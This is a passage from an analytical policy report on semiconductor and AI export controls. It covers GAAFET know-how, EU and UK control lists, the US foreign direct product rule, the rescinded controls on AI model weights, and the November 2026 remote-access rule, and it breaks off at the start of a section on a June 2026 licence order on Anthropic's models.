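The exception gives allies an incentive to adopt the American text, because doing so saves their companies the cost and delay of American licences. BIS alone decides who has qualified, so no other government can block an entry or an applicant, as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement. But the exception creates no obligations between the eligible countries. It does not oblige Germany, for example, to waive its own licences for Japan or to tell Japan about a sale it has refused.

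The standard is also modest, because BIS asks only for "equivalent technical controls", meaning that the same items need a licence. It does not consider whether an ally's officials would refuse the same buyers, a test the MATCH Act would apply. An ally could therefore qualify for the exception and still approve sales that BIS would have stopped.

### Know-how for gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate turns a current on and off. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the gate surrounds the channel through which the current flows. This reduces the current that leaks when the switch is off, so manufacturers can make the transistor smaller. Engineers have discussed the design publicly for decades, but the valuable knowledge is how to manufacture billions of these transistors on one chip with few defects.

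The American entry 3E905 and its European counterpart 3E505 therefore control know-how for developing or producing chips with these transistors. The European text expressly includes "process recipes", the settings for one step of production, such as its temperature, gas flow and duration. It excludes know-how for maintaining a machine or testing whether it is ready for production. It also generally excludes process design kits, the software a chip manufacturer gives customers so their designs will suit its factory. Without these exceptions, the entry would require licences for much of the ordinary contact between a factory and its suppliers and customers.

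BIS wrote separate terms for sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals, because the American chip industry employs many foreign engineers. The new rule's deemed export requirement does not apply to nationals of two groups of partner countries, which include South Korea and Taiwan. For nationals of China and other countries of concern, BIS issued a general licence, a standing permission that needs no application. It covers employees and contractors who were already at work on 6 September 2024 and extends to future versions of the same technology. The employer must report each year. The company needs an individual licence before sharing the technology with a Chinese national who joined later.

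The cut-off date kept existing teams together but left the knowledge with the people who already had it. BIS evidently preferred this to forcing American companies to remove experienced engineers from their projects. For quantum technology, BIS relied on another general licence for deemed exports, and asked the public what would happen if it removed that licence and applied a deemed export control.

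A separate general licence lets companies keep sharing gate-all-around know-how with certain recipients in the same partner countries if the development or production work began by 6 September 2024.

### The same recipe sent to Tokyo and Seoul

Suppose in January 2025 an American chip company wants to email a process recipe for a new project to a partner in Tokyo. The worldwide license requirement applies, but the table lists Japan for this know-how, so the company can use the exception and send the file without applying to BIS for a license. Other American rules still apply, including those on military end users.

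The recipe remains subject to the EAR in Japan. The Tokyo company may pass it to a laboratory in Germany under the same exception, which covers movement among the eligible countries. To send it to Shanghai, the company needs an American re-export licence and also a Japanese licence, because Japan now lists the know-how. The United States gains from the second requirement because Japanese officials would investigate a breach under Japanese law, whereas previously American officials could only enforce their own law from a distance.

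The company then decides to send the same file to a partner in Seoul. South Korea is not in the table, so the exception is unavailable. The general licence for existing work does not cover the transfer either, because the project began after September 2024. The company must therefore get a licence from BIS before sending the file.

A South Korean engineer at the company's American plant could study the recipe without a licence, because the deemed export requirement excludes South Korean nationals. Taking the recipe home to Seoul would be an export and would require a licence, though this is harder to enforce if the engineer has memorised the recipe than if it is in a file.

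South Korea and Taiwan are both missing from the table. This matters because Samsung, based in South Korea, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, are two of the very few companies that can mass-produce gate-all-around transistors. Slovenia, which has no comparable industry, is eligible. Eligibility shows which governments had matched the American list by December 2024, but it is a poor guide to where the know-how is. The general licence for existing work probably did more than the exception to keep the industry running.

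### National lists in a single market

European countries had to introduce matching controls within a market that has no internal customs borders. Until the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, the EU based its controls only on decisions of the multilateral regimes, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *EU compiling national export controls lists*. Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control additional items for reasons of public security. The state notifies the Commission, which publishes the national lists together.

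Dombrovskis's warning about goods slipping out through a neighbouring country applies even more to know-how. In early 2025, a Dutch company with a gate-all-around recipe would have needed a Dutch licence to email it to Shanghai, but not to an affiliate in Leuven, because a transfer within the Union is not an export. Belgium was not in BIS's table for any item, which suggests that it had no matching controls. The affiliate could then probably have sent the recipe to Shanghai unless Belgian officials intervened.

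European law gives officials two ways to step in, but both require them to know about the deal. Under Article 10, a member state may require its own authorisation for an item on another state's published list (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Belgium could have used the Dutch list, but its authorities would first have had to tell the exporter that the sale raised a security concern. The Netherlands could have required a permit for the transfer to Leuven if the company already knew that the file would go on to Shanghai unchanged.

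Governments can choose whether to use these powers, and exporters can look up which ones have done so in notices such as the European Commission's *Information Note Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). A company has to follow several national systems to comply, but needs to find only one gap to avoid a control.

### The common European list of 2025

In its White Paper of 24 January 2024, the Commission proposed putting the blocked items on the common list so that the same controls would start in every member state at once. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that all 27 had accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November, almost 22 months after the White Paper but less than six months after the governments' common commitment.

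The 2025 list adds the quantum computers, the transistor know-how, etching and deposition machines, and equipment for very low temperatures. It also covers powerful AI chips. In the Leuven case, the affiliate would now need a Belgian licence to send the recipe to Shanghai, and Belgian officials would enforce a rule that binds them directly.

National lists have become less important since then, but some remain. Denmark withdrew its list in March 2026 (Lester, 2026, *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list*). The Commission's compilation of July 2026 still contained lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Dutch list covers lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, and the Finnish list covers AI chips and related computers and technology.

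Lithography shows why a government might keep its own control list. The new EU entry for immersion machines uses the overlay limit that the Dutch government chose in 2023, but omits the older machines that the Netherlands added in 2024. Whenever one government controls an item before the others do, the item could still be exported through a member state that doesn't control it. That hardly matters for these machines, because only ASML makes them and it makes them in the Netherlands. It would matter more for a recipe or a computer file, which is much easier to move.

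### The update of 2026 and the British list

The Commission announced the next update on 14 September 2026. It took effect on 20 November, a day after it was published as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the German customs software company AEB. The update adds machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers, more EUV equipment, more kinds of integrated circuit, and know-how for developing gas turbine compressors. Like the 2025 list, it combines decisions of the regimes with commitments the member states accepted among themselves.

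Britain was due to make similar changes on 1 December, subject to parliamentary procedure. The official notice, which Mr. Sanctions reprinted in *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), lists chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, and attributes the changes to Britain's "wider international commitments". Britain left the EU in 2020, so a commitment among the 27 EU members would not have bound it. The common timing and subject matter suggest that a wider group of governments negotiated the additions together. None of them has published such an agreement or a list of its members. As with the 2023 equipment agreement, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government that is late had agreed to make the changes.

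### Who decides what Europe controls

The Commission's authority to add blocked items is debatable. Article 17 lets it amend the common list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the international regimes, as quoted in Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. The provision was easy to apply while regime members agreed on the lists, but it does not address a text that most members of a regime support and one has vetoed.

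On the European Commission's broad reading of the provision, governments can accept a commitment as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement even though the Arrangement itself has adopted nothing. In the memorandum that accompanied the 2025 list, the Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for the difficulty of reaching decisions and relied on the commitments of 23 May (European Commission, 2025).

A stricter reading would limit the Commission to what a regime has decided. The preamble to the 2025 regulation gives this reading some support, since it says that decisions on listed items are taken "within the framework of internationally agreed dual-use controls". The same preamble says that the member states accepted the commitments "also as members" of Wassenaar, which fits 26 of them but not Cyprus, the only EU country outside the Arrangement.

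In practice, no government had a reason to challenge the list, because all 27 had already accepted it. But their consent also set an expectation that the Commission will ask every government before it adds items. If that expectation holds, the EU can act without Russia's agreement, which the Wassenaar Arrangement requires, but any member state can veto a new control. Hungary or Malta could then hold up an item that France and Germany wanted, and its supporters would have to go back to national lists.

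The Commission's power to amend the list initially ran for five years, ending in September 2026. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 24 July, counted seven uses of that power and requested a tacit five-year extension. The extension evidently took effect, since the Commission announced its next list a few days after the original term ended. The Commission is also evaluating the whole regulation, and its public consultation closed on 15 October.

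Member states still decide on individual licences, which is the more important power. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026), China was the largest destination for licensed EU dual-use exports, with 25 percent of their value, ahead of the United States with 21 percent. National authorities refused 487 transactions. A common entry for a transistor recipe therefore ensures that a national authority will examine a sale to China, but the 27 governments could still decide differently.

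### AI chips are listed, but AI methods and weights are not

The 2025 European list has no entry for AI models, their weights or training methods, and the published summaries of the 2026 additions mention none. None of the American entries that the licence exception covers is for these items either. The United States briefly had an entry for model weights, introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published that November, formally rescinded it.

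The European list does reach the hardware. Unlike adjusted peak performance, the measure in the new chip entry also counts arithmetic on short numbers. It is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Multiplying by b lets officials compare a chip that handles many short numbers with one that handles fewer long ones. The European threshold is 6,000.

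Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 156 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. That is below the European threshold but above the 4,800 that the United States set in 2023. An A100 could thus need an American licence for export to China without being on the European list. One example in the European regulation says that a chip reaches a TPP of 6,000 with 150 trillion of these operations a second at 16 bits, but the formula gives 4,800. The drafters seem to have adapted the American text and changed only one of its two examples.

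The entries for AI hardware probably do not control training methods. The European list does control know-how for the "use" of computers that contain listed chips, and developers use such computers to train models. But the General Technology Note limits the control to know-how that is peculiarly responsible for the listed performance. TPP is a theoretical maximum that does not depend on how well a chip is used, so a better training method can get more out of the chip without raising its TPP.

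A possible exception arises because the list covers software specially designed to develop the listed computers. If weights count as software, a model built specifically to design AI computers might need a licence, but a general model that happened to be good at chip design would not.

### Whether an AI entry could follow the same path

Governments could use the same procedure for AI without Russia's consent. A few of them would draft a control-list entry, and each would adopt it at home. The Commission would add it to the EU's common list once all 27 member states had agreed, and BIS would waive American licence requirements for countries that had adopted matching controls. Whether this worked would depend mostly on what the entry said.

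The existing entries rely on numbers that an exporter can look up or measure, such as a chip's peak speed or a quantum computer's error rate. The obvious number for an AI model is the amount of computation used to train it. For a common type of model, engineers estimate this as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, D is the number of pieces of text in the training data, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. A model with one trillion weights that learned from 20 trillion pieces of text would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An official who obtained the file could count the weights but could not tell how much text the developer had used, so governments would have to rely on developers' records. They would also need a common rule for counting later stages of training and for models that learn from the answers of a larger one. These problems are difficult, but not obviously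 harder than agreeing on a scale for quantum computers.

A training method has no comparable number, because its value depends on how much computation it saves or what abilities it adds, and both vary with the model, the data and the team's skill. The gate-all-around entry avoids this problem by naming a type of product and controlling the know-how for making it. An AI entry could similarly name models above a training threshold, but it would miss the many methods that work just as well on smaller models.

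Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a transfer. For transistor know-how, BIS accepted the British and European lists as equivalent, even though British and European law covers fewer transfers than American law. An American company may need a licence to explain the know-how to a Chinese engineer in Oregon, while a British company generally needs none to do the same in Bristol. This difference is tolerable when the engineer would need a factory costing billions to use the know-how. It would matter much more for an AI method that a new employer with enough chips could try within days. To agree on AI controls, either Britain and the EU would have to regulate conversations with foreign colleagues, or the United States would have to accept the difference.

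The terms for existing staff would be just as important. If a government copied the gate-all-around licence, AI labs could keep their Chinese researchers on current projects and share later versions of the controlled methods with them. That would avoid breaking up teams that depend heavily on foreign talent. But people who already knew the most valuable methods would keep learning new ones and could take that knowledge with them if they left.

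Model weights fit the procedure better than methods do because they are stored in files. A company can log each transfer, and existing rules on electronic exports would apply in both Europe and America. The American incentive would also work, because allied companies that wanted to run an American model in their own data centres would press their governments to qualify for the exception. Weights that anyone can download, including those of the leading Chinese models, would probably still be exempt.

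Secret methods are also hard to control through a public list, because exporters can obey an entry only if it describes the item clearly enough for them to recognise it. Everyone in the chip industry already knew what a gate-all-around transistor was, so governments could list it without revealing how to make one. If a lab discovered an unexpected way to train a model, every rival would learn what to look for from an entry precise enough to control it, while a vague entry would cover ordinary research across the industry.

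## The American foreign direct product rule applied to technology and model weights

When other governments refuse to adopt matching control lists, the United States can still apply its own law abroad, chiefly through the foreign direct product rule. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to the weights of AI models trained abroad, but it never enforced the extension. BIS has no such rule for training methods, which are much harder to trace to an American source.

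### From American parts to American tools

The 25 percent threshold for technology that mixes American and foreign know-how is part of the de minimis rule, which also covers foreign products with American parts. The rule generally exempts items whose American share is too small to matter:

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ total value of the product

Controlled content means content that would need an American licence for the same destination. A German machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of controlled American parts has an American share of 20 percent. The machine falls under the EAR if it goes to Iran, for which the threshold is 10 percent, but not if it goes to China.

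Some items have no threshold. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates any controlled American encryption technology is subject to the EAR. For certain know-how about jet engines, BIS claims authority as soon as someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it. An engineer who looks something up in a controlled American document could bring a European design under American law. A similar rule for a listed AI training method would avoid having to price the method's American share, but officials would still have to find out whether engineers abroad had consulted or used the controlled material.

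The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and does not depend on American content. An item must meet two tests to fall under it. The production test concerns what the item is and how it was made. The item must either be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory abroad in which an essential machine is itself such a direct product. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using the technology or software, including processes and services. The destination test concerns where the item is going or who is involved in the sale.

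An item that meets both tests is subject to the EAR but does not necessarily need a licence, as BIS (2022) clarified when it gathered the versions of the rule into one section.

The oldest version of the rule, for items controlled for national security, is fairly narrow. It applies to the products of American technology only if a foreign company had to give a written assurance, before receiving the technology, about where the technology and its products would go. Later versions also bind companies that gave no such assurance.

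### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The best-known challenge to American claims over foreign-made items came in 1982, when the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. European manufacturers had contracts to supply turbines and compressors, and several used designs licensed from the American company General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The extension covered contracts they had already signed.

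European governments wanted the gas and the orders. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid four companies, including John Brown, which built turbines in Scotland, from complying with the ban. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. The companies shipped the equipment, and the Commerce Department retaliated by cutting several of them off from American goods and technology.

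The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, sent Washington its legal objections in August 1982. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do abroad. The companies were working in Europe, and the Community regarded a company as a national of the country where it was incorporated, so neither principle supported the American ban. The Community also denied that goods or technology have a nationality, so in its view the use of a General Electric design in a Scottish factory gave the United States no authority over the factory's owner.

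A state can sometimes claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that threatens its essential security or has direct effects on its territory. The Community argued that sales of pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union did neither. The United States also argued that some of the manufacturers had consented to its jurisdiction, because their licence agreements obliged them to follow American export rules. The Community replied that a private contract cannot give a government jurisdiction that international law denies it.

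A Dutch court reached a similar conclusion in September 1982. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company, had refused to deliver seismic sensors to a French buyer because they were bound for the Soviet Union. The court found that international law did not allow the United States to apply its ban to a Dutch company, and ordered Sensor to deliver. But the court decided the case on the subsidiary's nationality, so it did not settle whether American jurisdiction extends to American technology abroad.

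Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. He said the allies had agreed on a tougher approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied joining any such agreement. The United States did not give up its legal claim, and the direct product rule stayed in force.

### Huawei in 2020 and advanced chips in 2022

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send the company anything subject to the EAR. But Huawei designed many of its own chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. The chips' American content did not exceed the de minimis threshold, because the American machines in TSMC's factories did not count as content.

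In May 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so BIS dropped the design condition in August 2020. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* traces the current licence requirement to that change. The requirement applies to any foreign item made with specified American technology if Huawei is a party to the transaction or the item will go into Huawei's products.

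TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Unlike France in the Dresser case, Taiwan's government did not order the company to continue. TSMC also had little reason to resist, because it needed a steady supply of American machines, parts and software to keep its factories running, whereas a turbine manufacturer could finish its order with a design it already had.

*Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a history by Learn Export Compliance, describes how BIS then reused the approach against other targets. The versions below matter most for AI and for relations with allies.

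| Version | What it covers | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Any item made with specified American electronics, computer or telecoms technology | Huawei and listed affiliates, anywhere |
| Russia and Belarus, February 2022 | Listed items made with American technology on the control list | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
| Advanced computing, October 2022 | AI chips, computers that contain them, and know-how for making either | At first mainly China; worldwide since January 2025 |
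| Supercomputers, October 2022 | Any item made with specified American technology | Supercomputers in China |
| Listed Chinese computing organisations, October 2022 | Any item made with specified American technology | The organisations on the list, anywhere |
| AI model weights, January 2025 | Closed weights above a training threshold | Worldwide, but BIS never enforced it |

The advanced computing rule prevented a Chinese company from avoiding the controls on Nvidia's chips by designing an equivalent and having TSMC make it. In October 2023 BIS extended the rule to more destinations and to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate. It also rewrote the definition of a controlled chip, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

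### When know-how is the product of know-how

The production test works well for chips because it requires only one essential machine in a factory to be a direct product of American technology, and almost no advanced factory can do without American machines. BIS counts testing equipment as essential, so a factory that bought its lithography machines from the Netherlands and its deposition machines from Japan would still fall under the rule if it inspected its wafers with equipment from KLA.

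The facts are also fairly easy to establish, since a factory's operator and the companies that service its machines know which machines it has. BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to warn customers that an item may fall under the rule. The certificate is optional, and the official who signs it attests only to what they know, according to the text on CustomsMobile. For chips this is often enough, because a customer who doubts a certificate can ask about the machines.

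American law already treats some know-how as a direct product. The advanced computing rule covers technology for producing AI chips, including technology that Chinese companies develop for use in a chip factory. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip with American design software, the design can be subject to the EAR when it goes to a factory abroad. The design is a direct product of the software because engineers use the software to produce the file that the factory receives.

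A training method rarely has such a clear origin. If a researcher in Paris translates a controlled American document, the translation is still American technology. If the researcher builds on a published American paper, there is no controlled input. The case is harder when the researcher hears a controlled idea from a former colleague in California, spends months on experiments and ends up with something different. It would be hard to argue that the resulting method is the "immediate" product of the original idea, especially if the experiments lasted a long time.

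BIS might instead argue that the rule applies because the experiments ran on American chips, treating the lab as a plant and the chips as testing equipment essential to producing the method. But the chips in a lab don't produce a method the way a factory's machines produce chips. They produce measurements that researchers use to work out what to try next. A researcher might also have derived the method on paper and used the chips only to confirm it. A court would have to decide how much a method must depend on experiments run on American chips for the rule to cover it.

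The argument would be stronger if an American AI model had proposed the method, because the method would then be the output of software or technology in much the same way as a chip design. BIS would need to write a rule that named such models as an input, which no existing version does. That rule would also apply to a large amount of ordinary work, because scientists and programmers everywhere use American models.

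The main obstacle in any of these cases would be proof. A method can't be traced by a serial number, and its inventors may not know which conversation gave them the idea. To show a breach, BIS would need access to the lab's notes, messages and staff, most of which would be in a country whose government might not want to help. Breaches involving chips are easier to prove because the machines that made the chips are usually still in the factory.

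### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and limited how many most countries could receive. The White House presented the rule in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as a way to keep the technology from moving offshore and have the world's AI run "on American rails".

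The rule also put model weights on the American control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS classified the weights as technology, whereas Wassenaar's members have not had to decide how to classify them.

BIS controlled weights instead of designs or code because many designs are public and rivals can often reverse-engineer the rest. Without the weights, a rival would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model. BIS did not control training methods or address them in this reasoning, although the same document says that secret advances in these methods let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing power.

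Two counting rules dealt with problems that any later control on weights would also face. The first covered models trained on a larger model's output. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it. A developer therefore could not avoid the entry by training a large unpublished model and then teaching a small one to imitate it.

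The second rule raised the threshold as open models improved. Closed weights were exempt if the model had been trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If matching the open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence. This avoided controlling what anyone could download, but it also meant that a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a better model.

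Published weights were exempt whatever their size. BIS knew of no open model above 10²⁶ operations at the time, and a closed model well ahead of the open ones would have stayed under control. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this and the other exemptions left the control "largely symbolic", which is an overstatement for the models it was meant to cover. The criticism is stronger as a forecast, because the control would have protected only the lead that closed models had at any moment.

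The American claim over foreign weights depended on the chips used to train them. American tools and software help to make AI chips in Taiwan, so those chips can be subject to the EAR. BIS widened the advanced computing rule to cover these chips in every country. It then treated the chips as a major component of a plant, and the weights as the plant's product. A French model trained on Nvidia chips in France thus became subject to American law, even if its developer had no American owner, staff or documents. Compressing or further training the weights did not remove them from the rule, even if the developer used other chips to do so.

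This claim went further than the one the allies had rejected in 1982. John Brown had signed a licence for an American design, whereas a French lab had only bought or rented hardware. If technology has no nationality, as the European Community maintained, it is hard to see how an American chip could make everything computed on it American.

BIS limited the claim with an exception for 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in these places or in the United States could receive controlled weights without applying for a licence, and could keep them anywhere except in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS would normally refuse a licence to companies based elsewhere. The weights control also did not apply to sharing with regular employees of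 companies from the partner countries, whatever their nationality, so those companies would not have had to keep foreign engineers away from their own models.

The exception required strict security wherever the weights were stored. The conditions, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), included dedicated storage devices, vetting of staff with access to the data centre, and limits on how fast data could leave through any connection. One condition required data centres to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high level of protection as weights. This was the closest the rule came to controlling methods, since the owner of such techniques could still give them away without a licence.

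The rule imposed no new requirements on customers who used a model over the internet, the kind of access at issue in the later dispute over Anthropic.

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the text remained in the regulations, and the paragraph on model weights was still there on 1 October 2026, according to TIMEWELL's guide for Japanese exporters, *FDPR Foreign Direct Product Rule Expansion* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and deleted the entry for weights.

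However, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule for chips, which is the first part of the legal chain. A future administration that wanted to control foreign weights again would need to restore only the second part.

### A Paris lab sends its weights, then its method

Suppose the AI Diffusion Rule were in force. An independent French lab has trained a closed model in Paris with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips. The model is better than any published one, and an Indian company in Mumbai wants to run it on its own computers.

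The weights pass the production test because the chips are subject to the EAR and the model is above the threshold. They pass the destination test because the rule applied worldwide. India was not among the 18 partners, so the lab would need a licence from BIS, which would probably refuse it. French and European law would require no licence, so BIS would have to rely on its power to cut the lab off from American chips.

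The lab then sends only its training method, in a ten-page email, and needs no one's permission to do so. Neither the entry for weights nor any other version of the direct product rule covers the method. The American control list also expressly excludes know-how for using the main class of AI computers. The de minimis rule does not let BIS control the email either, because no American training method was on the list, so the controlled American share is zero.

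| What the Paris lab does | Result under the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a British company in London | No application, if the storage meets the security conditions |
| Sends the weights to its own office in Mumbai | No application, if the storage meets the security conditions |
| Sends the weights to the Indian company | American licence needed, with refusal likely |
| Sells the Indian company access to the model in Paris | No licence |
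| Publishes the weights | No licence |
| Emails the training method to the Indian company | No licence |

The method could be worth more to the Indian company than the file. If the method halves the computation needed, the company can train an equally good model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the weights fall below the threshold. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform nearly a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Training would take just under eight months on 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. That many chips would have used up about a fifth of India's basic allowance under the rule for 2025 to 2027. The limits on chips would have slowed the transfer of capability more than the control on weights would have.

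Since 19 November 2026 the lab has needed no American licence for the weights either. BIS could not easily send the lab a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, because that kind of order applies to items subject to the EAR, which no longer cover weights trained in Paris.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The document that ended the AI Diffusion Rule put a different kind of pressure on third countries. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, American export controls therefore did not bar data centres from renting chips to customers in countries that could not import them.

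The new rule controls the chips instead of the service. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a customer based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to such a customer's subsidiary. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. BIS adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

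The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The control therefore starts far below the scale of a leading training run, and it also covers smaller models and the everyday use of large ones. Recommendation systems on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

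BIS also applies the rule to chips that have already left the United States. A Malaysian data centre that bought chips for local customers needs an American licence to rent them to a Chinese company later, even though no chip has moved. According to Morrison Foerster, there is no de minimis exemption for chips inside foreign equipment, and operators must add up the capacity of data centres that work as one network. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

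The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can get chips in these countries more easily than a local competitor can.

The most direct threat is to governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. The foreign companies and individuals involved could be put on the Entity List or under a temporary export ban. Import restrictions would be a notable escalation because they could hurt industries unrelated to chips. A government could be penalised without breaking any agreement, just for failing to stop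 conduct that may be legal under its own law.

The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to find enough computing power abroad to use a training method, but does not stop the company from learning the method. Other controls cover chips inside China. A customer might evade the rule by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators or hiding behind a company registered elsewhere. BIS requires operators to investigate who owns their customers, but operators depend largely on records that the customers supply. By early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to judge its results.

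### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

American officials of both parties have valued the direct product rule for its speed. BIS announced the version for Russia on the day of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. Russia would have vetoed any such step in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Supporters of the MATCH Act in Congress make the related argument that allies will match American controls only if they know the consequences of refusing.

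The Russia rule is good evidence of this leverage, because BIS exempted countries that adopted similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so its trade minister went to Washington. It secured an exemption within about a week by committing to tighter controls of its own. The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands from the equipment rule of December 2024 worked in a similar way. In these cases the United States used its claim of jurisdiction partly as a starting point for negotiation, and the ally ended up enforcing its own law.

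Allied governments object that the United States treats them as subordinates by making this threat. The AI Diffusion Rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, off the list of partners. The European Commission publicly objected to restrictions that treated members of a single market differently. The Dutch government made similar complaints about the MATCH Act in 2026, though the Netherlands had long been among the favoured partners. Such resentment makes the controls harder to enforce, because American officials need allied customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence services to detect breaches in allied countries.

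Industry's main objection is that customers will remove American technology from their products. Oracle, an American cloud company, argued in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would hand much of the market to Chinese competitors. Satellites provide a precedent. After the United States tightened its controls on them in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold China satellites that it advertised as free of American arms-controlled parts. The claim turned out to be unreliable because an American supplier had misclassified some of its components. The episode supports both sides, since Thales went to great trouble to avoid American parts but did not fully succeed.

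Some products are easier than others to redesign without American technology. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei turned to SMIC for its phone chips, but SMIC made those partly with American equipment. An AI lab could escape a rule based on American chips by training on Chinese ones, though training would be slower and less convenient. Training methods need no redesign, because most contain no controlled American technology.

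Enforcement has a mixed record even for hardware. In 2023 Seagate, a hard-drive maker run largely from California, agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei in breach of the 2020 rule. The case shows that BIS can punish a company with a large American business. But in 2024 researchers at TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, which had apparently produced it for another Chinese customer. TSMC had strong reasons to obey the rule but did not know where its chip would end up.

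Both cases began with objects that someone could count or take apart. A foreign lab that depends on American chips has the same reason as TSMC to fear losing its supply, so the United States could threaten it just as effectively for sharing a training method. But the United States would first have to learn that the lab had shared the method, and inspectors can't tell from a model trained in Shenzhen who explained the method to its developers.

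## The American licence order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter exempted no country. By contrast, BIS publishes the foreign direct product rule, so other governments can read what it covers and which countries it exempts. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

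### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, particularly those about hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

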